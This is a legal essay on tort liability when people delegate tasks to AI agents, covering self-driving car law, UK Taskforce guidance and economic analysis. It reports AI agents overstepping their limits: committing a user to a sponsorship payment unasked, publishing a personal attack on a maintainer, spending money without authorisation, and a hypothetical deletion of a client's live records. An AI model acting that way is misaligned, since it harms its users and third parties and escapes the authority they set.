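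Reliance therefore excuses a delegator only where the task needs skill they lack. Even then, they must do what a layperson can. lawreports.nz (1958) summarises a New Zealand appeal in which the jury had to decide whether an unskilled occupier had taken the reasonable care expected of a layman in selecting the contractor, supervising the work and inspecting the result.

Cutting the dental software firm's cloud bill involved one task like the lift and one like the icy step. Comparing storage plans takes technical knowledge, so the office manager could reasonably leave it to the agent. Finding out whether a clinic still needs its records takes a phone call. But the timing of the check differs from the icy step case. The step stayed icy until the boy arrived, so checking it after the cleaner had gone would have prevented the accident. The records had no backup, so checking the storage account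 after the deletion would have been useless. The office manager needed to check before anything was deleted, for example by having the agent list its proposed deletions and stop.

Users also cannot rely on a helper to avoid a danger that they know about and the helper cannot see. Housing Today reports that West & Co hired an experienced joiner, Mr Eden, to replace the windows of a house. The wall above one window had no lintel to support it, and it collapsed and injured him. Nobody could have discovered the missing lintel by looking at the house, but West & Co knew that houses on the estate lacked them, and the Court of Appeal held that it should have warned him. The injured person was the contractor, not a stranger, but the same reasoning applies. If the office manager knew that the clinic was on holiday, the firm could hardly blame the agent for treating two quiet weeks as a sign of disuse.

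*Haseldine* helps professionals less, because they often have the skill to check the work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case discussed in *Acting with AI*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended the citations after others questioned whether the decisions existed. The court sanctioned the lawyers. They could have checked the citations themselves, since confirming that a case exists is about the easiest part of legal research.

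### Cars that drive themselves

Parliament has gone further for self-driving cars than the courts have for lifts. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person in a self-driving car who could take the controls but is not controlling it. While an officially authorised self-driving feature is on, that person is not guilty of any offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light.

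The protection can also continue after the person takes over. If the car pulls out into fast traffic and its user then grabs the wheel, the user is not guilty of an offence for what the car has already done, unless their own driving afterwards also contributes by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The Act incorporates the fourth premise of the argument. Under its definition, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Requiring the user to watch the road anyway would have defeated most of the car's purpose.

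But the user-in-charge keeps several duties:

- They must take over when the car demands it. The immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out, although the car must still deal safely with a user who fails to respond.
- They must be fit to drive. The Act treats them as the driver for most other purposes, and Wallens (2024), in *Changing lanes*, explains that they must be trained and sober.
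- They must not use a car in an obviously dangerous state. The test is what would have been obvious to a competent and careful user at the moment of switching the feature on. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies.
- They must not tamper with the equipment so that it drives itself in places or conditions outside its authorisation.
- They remain liable for unpaid tolls, and for bad parking if they choose to walk away from the car.

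Parliament removed the duty to watch the driving but added a criminal penalty for a careless handover, through the offence of using a dangerous car. That offence fits the view that delegation moves care to the start of the task better than the view that delegation reduces it.

Parliament could excuse the user because it made others responsible for the car's safety. A minister must first authorise the vehicle, using safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car can drive itself. The car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping it up to the standard. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw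 the authorisation. A user who could not reasonably have known of the withdrawal keeps the immunity.

39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers directly liable to people who suffer losses when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. These provisions have been in force since April 2021.

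The immunity is also limited. *Legal background* (2024), part of the official notes to the 2024 Act, describes it as immunity from criminal liability, and 39 Essex Chambers points out that the 2018 Act did not change the law on when a driver or manufacturer might be liable for an accident. The user therefore still has a legal duty of care to a pedestrian, but it matters less in practice because the pedestrian can claim from the insurer without first proving that the user was careless.

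Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, still marked the user-in-charge provisions as not in force. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that most of Part 5, on permits for automated taxi and bus services, took effect on 15 May 2026, and that limits on marketing cars as "self-driving" will follow on 7 January 2027. Much of the rest awaits further regulations. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme* (2026), the Act should start coming fully into force in late 2027. When Uber and the British company Wayve launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London in September 2026, they kept drivers on board (Lewis, 2026, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*).

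### The agent that agreed to sponsor Davos

An office manager who starts a cloud agent has no authorised entity or directly liable insurer behind them. *Acting with AI* argues for a lighter duty for some users without a new statute, by applying the American common law of contractors to AI agents.

The framework relies on the control test, which courts use to tell employees from contractors. An employer controls how a worker does the job and is vicariously liable for the worker's wrongs, while a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongs. A user who gives an agent a vague goal specifies only the result, so *Acting with AI* treats that user as a contractor's client. Liability for a harmful method should then fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent's powers unconstrained, and not automatically on the user.

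Not every use of AI fits this pattern. A person who directs a system step by step is using a tool, and ordinary product liability law applies. At the other extreme, an agent may drop the user's goal and pursue another. *Acting with AI* compares this to a "frolic", the legal term for when an employee leaves their work to pursue business of their own, for which the employer is not liable. The user would likewise not be liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that allowed it.

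A court would sort the cases by using the log of the agent's actions to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals and actions connect the goal to the step? Did the step fall within the agent's permissions? And did the agent take a high-risk action, such as committing money or affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

The main example is one of the sponsorship cases. In March 2026, the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually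 paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into a conference, so the agent was pursuing the goal Heyneman had set. But he had not authorised that method, and the agent committed him to a large payment without asking. Under the control test, his liability depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the method. *Acting with AI* concludes that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. If the product had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer, the toolmaker or the deployer may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments, he might share the fault.

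That seems a fair result, but the case has little bearing on a duty of care to strangers, because the dispute was over whether Heyneman owed money under a deal he had never approved, and the clearest loss was his own. In a harder example from the same paper, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom to blog and had not read the post. *Acting with AI* is less favorable to the user here, since the operator may be liable for knowingly giving the agent too much freedom, or for carrying on despite signs of trouble, which comes close to ordinary negligence.

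The control test can also expose a careful user to more liability than a careless one. A user who types "arrange meetings, send at most ten emails and spend nothing" controls the agent's methods more than one who types "get me into Davos", and so looks more like an employer. Section 2(4)(b) avoids this problem because an occupier who checks the contractor's competence and work strengthens their defence. Any version of the contractor analogy for AI should likewise treat the limits a user sets as precautions, not as evidence that the user was running the job.

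According to *Acting with AI*, the Californian statute AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defence. This rules out the crudest form of the argument, but a user could still argue that they chose a suitable agent and gave it sensible limits. Similarly, the landlord in *Haseldine* won because he had engaged competent engineers. Their freedom to choose their own methods would not have been a defence if he had hired amateurs.

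### What an agent lacks

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* gives the contractor analogy some support by noting that modern agents choose the means of a task while people set the ends. But it also says that agents lack the consciousness and culpability on which legal accountability depends. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because courts developed the rules on contractors for helpers who are legally accountable for their actions.

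As with section 409, the landlord's protection in *Haseldine* was tolerable because the passenger could sue the engineers instead. A human go-between who signed a sponsorship deal without authority could be personally liable to the organisers for claiming to have it. When an AI agent does the same, the organisers must pursue the user or a company that made the software. If the user has a lighter duty and the company's terms exclude liability, the injured party may recover nothing.

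Contractors can also carry insurance, and so can users of AI. *Acting with AI* mentions a policy for small businesses that the insurer HSB introduced in March 2026. But liability insurance generally pays only when the policyholder is liable. A rule that excused the dental software firm would also excuse its insurer, and the clinic would gain nothing from the policy. The 2018 Act solves this problem for cars by making the insurer directly liable.

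Licences and qualifications help an unskilled person tell a competent helper from an incompetent one. The landlord could also ask whether the engineers had looked after other lifts. An agent may have an excellent record too, but its abilities can be more uneven than a person's. A human administrator skilled enough to reorganise the firm's storage would probably also ask why a paying customer's database had become inactive. A user cannot safely assume that an agent would do the same, so its good record on one task is weaker evidence of how it will perform on a related one.

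Finally, contractors have reputations and consciences. An engineer whose lift falls may lose customers and feel terrible, and both are reasons to work carefully when the landlord isn't looking. Users can't count on an AI agent to have either reason. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but one clinic's lost appointments will hardly damage the reputation of a company with millions of users.

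### Warranties and certificates

Defenders of a lighter duty can reply that these are gaps in the market for agents, not permanent features of AI. A developer could give a warranty promising to pay for harm its agent causes while doing certain tasks. The injured person would then have somebody to claim from, as the passenger in the lift did. The warranty would have to cover losses to third parties, since a refund to the dental software firm would not help the clinic's patients. The developer would also need enough money to honour it.

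A warranty mainly determines who pays for failures, and a user could still be careless with a fully guaranteed product. It is also some evidence of competence, because a developer that pays for failures has a reason to prevent them and to exclude tasks its agent does badly. If a warranty covers searching for savings but excludes deleting data, a user who allows deletions anyway cannot easily claim to have relied on the developer's judgment.

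Certification bears more directly on the user's duty. If an independent body had tested the agent on a particular task, a small firm could use the certificate to satisfy itself of the agent's competence, as section 2(4)(b) requires of occupiers. *Acting with AI* proposes four features that an inspector could look for:

- a requirement to get confirmation before high-risk actions;
- clear signs of uncertainty and of where information came from;
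- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal; and
- logs that reveal tampering.

The paper says courts can assess these features more easily than the reasonableness of an AI's output. It also concedes that the features need testing with real users, who may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. An agent could have all four features and still be poor at recognising a live database. A certificate would justify relying on the agent's judgment only if it were based on how well the agent did the work.

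Performance is easier to certify for driving than for office work. Britain has detailed traffic law, and the 2024 Act can define a car's infraction as anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were in control. No similar rules set out the right way to cut a cloud bill. An inspector could still test an agent on sample accounts and certify it for accounts of that sort, much as the Act ties a car's authorisation to particular places and conditions. A certificate might cover only accounts with a separate backup. The dental software firm had no such backup, and its office manager would have needed no technical skill to read that condition before starting the agent.

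## The view that the ordinary standard of reasonable care already gives the answer

On a third view, delegation changes the precautions a person should take but not the legal standard, which is the care a reasonable person would have taken in their position. If the office manager had cleared out the cloud account by hand, reasonable care would have meant opening each database before deleting it and phoning any customer whose records looked abandoned. With an agent, it would have meant making a backup, giving the agent a login that couldn't delete anything, or reading a list of proposed deletions before any were made.

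On this view, courts do not have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a crane, a lorry driver or a lift engineer. It also fits the way common-law judges extend old cases to new facts, one step at a time.

The fullest statement of this view is the 130-page *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted it for the Taskforce, which is chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, notes that courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

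### A careless user and an agent that nobody can sue

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the three features the drafters expected to cause legal uncertainty: inputs don't reliably predict outputs, the system's reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over what it produces. The Taskforce thinks none of these requires a new liability regime.

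The Taskforce starts from the fact that an AI is not a legal person, so the injured person has to sue a human being or a company. If the two sides have a contract, its terms will usually settle who pays. Otherwise the claim will normally be in negligence. According to Freshfields, the Taskforce thinks that careless users and the developers of narrowly targeted products are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than companies that train general-purpose models, because those companies often can't foresee how a particular customer will use their models.

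The dental software firm is therefore at serious risk of liability. It knew the task, the agent's login and whose records were in the account, while the model's developer knew none of this. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, says a court will often need to examine the AI that the defendant deployed and tested, the steps the defendant took to select a model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. The firm might be able to justify its choice of model and its decision to use AI, and still lose because it never tested the agent on a copy of the account.

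The firm could reply that the agent, not the manager, chose to delete the database. The Taskforce expects such replies to fail in most cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received.

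That conclusion comes from the Statement's discussion of causation, where the issue is whether an independent decision has broken the link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. Outside that context, it sounds close to strict liability. But the Taskforce also says that the person who suffers a loss generally bears it unless someone else was at fault. The two passages are consistent if the first means only that the agent's choice doesn't excuse someone who was already careless. Mandagere reports a supporting analogy with children, whose deliberate acts do not usually break the chain of causation. On this reading, a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be liable to the clinic in negligence, however autonomous its agent was.

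The Taskforce is less confident about the most autonomous systems. Agents that work in groups or with little human input can behave in ways that nobody intended or predicted. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for such behaviour unless tort law develops. The Taskforce's point is about providers, but an ordinary user is unlikely to foresee the behaviour any better.

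Proof may also be difficult, because it may be impossible to reconstruct why an agent did what it did. When a defendant's own breach of duty has made a fact hard to prove, English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere says the Taskforce would consider this approach where a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or where a professional should have written down why an output was reliable. A firm that let an agent run without keeping its log might face the same treatment. A log would not have saved the clinic's records, but a reasonable firm might still have a duty to keep one.

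If the agent's developer had carelessly left out a confirmation step and the firm had carelessly kept no backup, either could be liable, because avoiding either mistake would have saved the records. Sometimes no single wrongdoer's act determines whether the harm occurs. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one staffed entirely by people and the other run by an AI, which negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. A court could hold that each operator materially contributed to the damage, regardless of which one used the AI.

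### Duties that stay with the person who delegates

The final Statement also covers non-delegable duties, a topic missing from the draft. The name is slightly misleading, since people who owe such a duty may delegate the work, and usually do, but they remain legally responsible for its being done carefully.

The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In 2000, a ten-year-old pupil suffered a serious brain injury after getting into difficulties during a school swimming lesson. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, so the council was not vicariously liable for them. The pupil argued that the council's own duty went beyond taking care itself and required it to ensure that whoever taught her took care too. The lower courts struck out that argument, but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed and sent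 the case back for a judge to find the facts.

Leaving aside older cases about hazardous work and public highways, Lord Sumption identified five features of a non-delegable duty:

1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent, such as a patient, a child or a prisoner.
2. The claimant was already in the defendant's custody or care, and the defendant had taken on a positive duty to protect them.
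3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work personally or through others.
4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of that duty, together with the custody or control that goes with it.
5. The third party was negligent in performing that very function.

Sumption wanted to stop the exception from "eating up the rule" that people answer only for their own fault. He therefore held that the degree of risk could not by itself make a duty non-delegable. That holding makes it considerably harder to argue that every user should be answerable for an agent simply because agents are dangerous.

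The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals) that buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, but it can try to recover some or all of the damages from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Legal Futures' *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* reports that patients are already bringing claims against trusts over alleged AI failures.

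The example is straightforward if the developer was careless. It is harder if the tool misses a tumour even though the developer built and tested it properly and the hospital used it properly. Sumption's fifth feature requires a negligent third party, and software cannot be negligent. A court could ask whether a human radiologist who missed the same tumour would have been negligent, and treat the tool's failure in the same way. That would extend *Woodland*, since the council's duty was to secure careful teaching, not to guarantee that no child would be harmed. It is also debatable whether a company that supplies software takes over any custody of the patient, as the fourth feature requires.

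The dental software firm almost certainly owed the clinic no duty of this sort. The clinic is a business customer that can keep its own copies and choose another supplier, and nobody had taken it into their care. But the clinic may not need such a duty. Sumption observed that someone who contracts to do work carefully normally promises that whoever does the work will do it carefully. If the firm had promised to look after the clinic's records with reasonable care, it could not defend a contract claim by saying it had passed the job to someone else. A clinic that used an AI to read its patients' X-rays would be in a position much closer to the hospital's.

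These cases are useful to the ordinary-standard view because they make no special rule for AI. A school that owes a non-delegable duty owes it whether it uses staff, contractors or software. A customer who can rely only on ordinary negligence must prove fault whichever of these the defendant used.

### When the injured person was careless too

When the injured person was partly to blame, English courts may reduce the damages by as much as they think "just and equitable", taking account of how badly the claimant behaved and how much that behaviour contributed to the harm. This defence, called contributory negligence, never defeats an English claim completely.

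Pinsent Masons report that the Taskforce's examples include a user who ignores the warnings that come with an AI system and one who fails to intervene when errors first appear. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that commercial users are more likely than private ones to lose part of their damages in this way. Private users can also have their damages reduced. The Taskforce gives the example of a motorist who knowingly follows an AI's suggested route across soft, tidal sands, gets stuck and claims the cost of recovering the car. A reduction would seem appropriate because the motorist knew about the hazard.

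The dental software firm might argue that the clinic should have kept its own copy of the appointments. If a court put a fifth of the responsibility on the clinic, damages of $200,000 would fall to $160,000. The argument would be weak if the firm had advertised that customers never needed to worry about backups.

If the firm then sues the agent's developer for its own lost business, the missing backup may count against the firm again, this time by reducing its damages. The size of the reduction depends on what is fair between the firm and the developer, who may have sold the agent as safe to run unsupervised.

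### Lawyers who did not check and doctors who did not ask

Professionals have the clearest rules, because courts already judge them against competent members of their profession. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's description of reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Under the *Bolam* test, which English courts apply to doctors, a decision is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it and that opinion withstands logical analysis.

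Most court decisions on this question involve lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Kevin Castel fined lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting citations that an AI tool had invented. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but existing rules required lawyers to make sure their filings were accurate.

In June 2025 the High Court in London reached much the same position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, heard with a claim against Qatar National Bank. A barrister in *Ayinde* had cited five cases that did not exist. In the bank case, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. Dame Victoria Sharp said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, and that this was no different from their responsibility for a trainee's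 work. The solicitor was held to this duty even though he had not used the AI himself.

That comparison is about as close as any court has come to the view that the ordinary standard of reasonable care covers delegation to AI. The court also said that freely available AI tools could not do reliable legal research, a judgment about the tools of 2025. If the tools become reliable, a later court could accept lighter checks without lowering the standard.

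By 2026 the position had changed little. The Taskforce cites the invented authorities as evidence that using AI does not displace professional responsibility, and New Law Journal reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has held a consultation on AI. But none of these cases decided a negligence claim. The courts were enforcing duties that lawyers owe to the court, and a client suing over a false citation would still have to prove breach, causation and loss.

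Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists failures that the Taskforce thinks could make a professional negligent, including not investigating an AI system before using it, not understanding its limitations, not telling clients about it, putting confidential information into an insecure system, and using AI without proper testing or oversight. Most of these happen before the AI produces any output, which suggests that a professional who reads every word an AI writes could still have been careless in choosing it.

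A professional could also be liable for not using AI. The Taskforce's examples are a radiologist who doesn't use a highly effective and affordable tool for finding tumours, an auditor who checks a vast number of similar transactions for fraud by hand, and a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents. A&O Shearman doubt whether courts should interfere much with a professional's choice between suitable tools. The radiologist's case is the strongest because the choice could make a major difference to the patient. But even if a tool beats doctors on average, refusing to use it may be reasonable when a doctor has good reasons to distrust it for a particular patient.

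A doctor may also use an AI reasonably and receive a wrong answer. Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that there was no breach, so the patient would have to claim against whoever developed or supplied the tool. An NHS patient may also be able to claim against the trust under its non-delegable duty. The patient's chances of compensation are therefore very different in the two cases, even though the doctor took the same care.

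### Businesses that let AI deal with the public

Businesses usually have no professional body's rules to rely on, but a few rulings concern the AI systems they use to deal with other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

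The decision applies the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, without any theory of AI. It came from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas the dental software firm's agent deleted something. The Taskforce reaches a similar result for England where a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a court assessing negligence should focus on the careless decisions about design, testing and deployment that allowed the false statement.

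Warnings may help a business in England. A&O Shearman says a provider is less likely to be responsible for a statement if it clearly presents the output as AI-generated and disclaims any review. A German court gave less weight to that argument in June 2026. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, describes how Google's AI search summaries wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own statements and held the company directly liable. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the court was not persuaded that users could check for themselves or that they generally knew not to trust AI blindly. Google had built the AI and published its output, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a small business that bought a chatbot from another company.

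*Mobley v. Workday* is a federal case in California against a business that supplied AI to others. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had alledgedly delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

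*Mobley* offers little guidance on how careful an employer must be when it uses such software, because the employers are not defendants and discrimination law has its own tests. It does suggest that delegating a decision can expose the supplier to liability too, but nothing in Lin's reasoning rules out liability for the employer.

### How little law there is for private users

Nearly all this material concerns people at work. There is hardly any authority on a private person whose agent harms somebody else, and the Taskforce's motorist on the sands was the victim of the accident. One reason may be that the losses are often small. If an agent tidying a shared family album deletes a sister's photographs, she may be very upset but is unlikely to sue.

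The closest guidance comes from cases about household accidents. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder had fitted a new door handle himself. It came off in a visitor's hand, causing the visitor to fall and be injured. The Court of Appeal expected the householder to work as well as a reasonably competent carpenter doing such a small job, but not as well as a professional working under a contract. He had met that standard, so the visitor's claim failed.

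By analogy, the person with the photo album should do what a sensible amateur would, such as checking that deleted pictures can be recovered, but need not test the agent as a company would. The analogy fits less well when a private person uses an agent for something sensible amateurs wouldn't attempt, such as moving an elderly relative's savings between investments. Reasonable care might then mean leaving the job to someone qualified.

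### The learner driver

The ordinary standard is strict with beginners, which matters here because almost everybody is fairly new to AI agents. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston was having her third driving lesson from Mr Nettleship, a family friend, when she failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking his kneecap. The Court of Appeal held that she had to drive as well as a competent and experienced driver. Lord Denning accepted that a learner might be doing her best, but said that "his incompetent best is not good enough". The court halved the damages because Nettleship had been sharing control of the car.

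An office manager therefore can't plead that this was the firm's first agent. But *Nettleship* is harder to apply to AI than to driving. People broadly agree on what competent driving is, because millions of them drive and examiners test for it. With an agent, a court must first decide what the user was doing. If the manager was administering cloud storage, the comparison is with a competent administrator, who would have had a backup and probably wouldn't have trusted two weeks of silence. If the manager was using a consumer product to save money, the comparison is with other careful users of that product, many of whom might have done the same. Both comparisons apply the ordinary standard, but the firm could be liable under the first and not under the second.

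*Wells v Cooper* suggests judging a job by what it involves. Giving an agent the power to delete customers' records is risky administrative work, even if the instruction was easy to type, so the firm should at least have taken the precautions a competent small business takes before anyone touches live data. It would not have needed specialist expertise in AI.

Denning also relied on insurance in *Nettleship*, saying that the learner was not morally at fault but should bear the risk because she was insured. The law requires drivers to have insurance but has no such general requirement for people who use AI agents, so a strict objective standard could ruin a private user who made an innocent mistake. This weakens one of Denning's reasons for the rule, but not the case for applying it to a firm that is paid to hold other people's data.

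### What courts have yet to decide

The ordinary standard requires a user to be reasonable, which doesn't much help someone decide whether an agent should have permission to delete files. Courts fill in such details over many cases. In *Carroll Towing*, the court produced a working rule about daytime attendants on barges after a barge had sunk. The Taskforce expects judges to look at industry guidance and expert evidence in the meantime, and Mishcon de Reya note that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors has already published guidance on AI for its members. A dental software firm has no equivalent body to consult. The Statement cannot fill the gap either, because the Taskforce warns against relying on it in any particular circumstances, according to Mills & Reeve.

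*Amazon v. Perplexity*, from the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, is the 2026 ruling that comes closest to deciding who is responsible for an agent's act. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon sued under anti-hacking laws and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit set aside on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as new to the court.

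The decision depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site but never communicated directly with Amazon's servers. The judges therefore thought it likely that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. They left open claims in contract and tort, and said the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated directly with a website.

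This is good evidence that courts can attribute an agent's act to its user, but it does not show that the user was careless. The customers were not defendants, and Amazon did not claim they had been negligent. The reasoning may not apply to the dental software firm if its agent ran on the developer's servers and logged in to the cloud account from there.

Stanciuc reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that Congress is drafting bills and experts doubt that existing law covers agents that go rogue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) adds that responsibility may have to be divided among a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. Until courts have decided several such cases, each of these parties can plausibly say that another should have taken the reasonable precaution.

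More decisions would make the standard clearer, but they would not settle a question that Hawthorne raises in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, which is whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Negligence law has never required people to eliminate risk, and people injured by careful drivers have always faced the same problem. But if agents cause a great deal of harm despite everyone's reasonable care, the ordinary standard will leave many people like the clinic's owners to bear losses they did nothing to cause.

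## The view that developers should carry the duty, or that fault should not matter

To recover from the dental software firm in negligence, the clinic must prove that the firm was careless. Some economists, law professors and American legislators would first ask who can prevent such losses most cheaply and who should pay for those that nobody prevents, and they often answer that it is the developer. Others would make the firm pay for whatever its agent does, much as it already pays for its employees' mistakes. Either rule could leave the office manager's duty of care unchanged, but it would alter how much that duty affects who pays.

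### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

The economic argument goes back to the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should keep down the total cost of accidents and of efforts to avoid them. It should therefore put a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The Hand formula requires a court to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, but under Calabresi's approach the court only has to decide who is best placed to make that comparison and act on it.

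Suppose people give one company's agent ten million tasks a year, and each task carries an expected loss to third parties of 50 cents, or $5 million in all. The company could remove the risk with a safeguard costing $1 million, saving $4 million overall. Alternatively, users could check the agent's plan before each task. If each check took a dollar's worth of time, the checks would cost $10 million, twice the loss they could prevent.

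A user would not be negligent for skipping a check that costs $1 if the accidents it would prevent cost only 50 cents on average. Making users pay for those accidents anyway would not persuade them to check, since paying for the accidents would still be cheaper on average.

Making users pay for accidents might still get the safeguard built. Spread over ten million tasks, the safeguard costs ten cents a task, and a user who expects to pay 50 cents for accidents should be willing to pay ten cents more for an agent that has none. When it was unclear who could avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi favoured placing it on the party who could most easily pay someone else to prevent it. But this bargain works only if users know the expected loss and can tell a safe agent from a dangerous one. Most users will never see an accident, while the developer can measure the accident rate over ten million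 tasks.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives an example of a failure that the developer was better placed to fix than the user, because one repair would protect every user. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation, and the same failed safeguard might have let it spend far more.

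The answer reverses when the user knows something the developer cannot find out. Suppose 100,000 of the ten million tasks involve deleting customers' records, and these account for $4.5 million of the expected loss, or $45 each. The agent can't tell an abandoned database from one whose owner is on holiday. The developer could stop it from deleting anything, but users would then lose, say, $6 million in savings. The user can settle the question by phoning the customer, at a cost of $5.

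| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguard, if it works on every task | $1 million | $5 million | $4 million gain |
| $1 check by every user | $10 million | $5 million at most | Loss of $5 million or more |
| Ban on deletions, if only users know which data are live | $6 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million loss |
| $5 phone call before each deletion of records | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $4 million gain |

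The office manager who typed "cut our cloud bill" may not have realised that this was one of the 100,000 risky tasks, and so may not have known to phone the clinic. The developer can't tell which data are live, but it can make the agent stop and ask before deleting anything, and the manager can then make the call. The easiest way to prevent the loss therefore takes a little work from both, so a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them fits the case badly.

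### How carefully people act, and how often

A developer that left out the $1 million safeguard would already be negligent under the Hand formula, because the safeguard would have prevented $5 million in losses. Cheapest-avoider reasoning therefore supports a demanding duty of care for developers, but making them pay even when they were careful requires a further argument.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the choices about design, training and safety are known only inside a few companies. A court that never learns of a possible safeguard can't blame anyone for leaving it out. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was at fault, which gives it a reason to look for safeguards that courts don't know about.

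Another argument, from the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is that negligence law influences how carefully people act but not how often. Careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no financial reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to make a trip.

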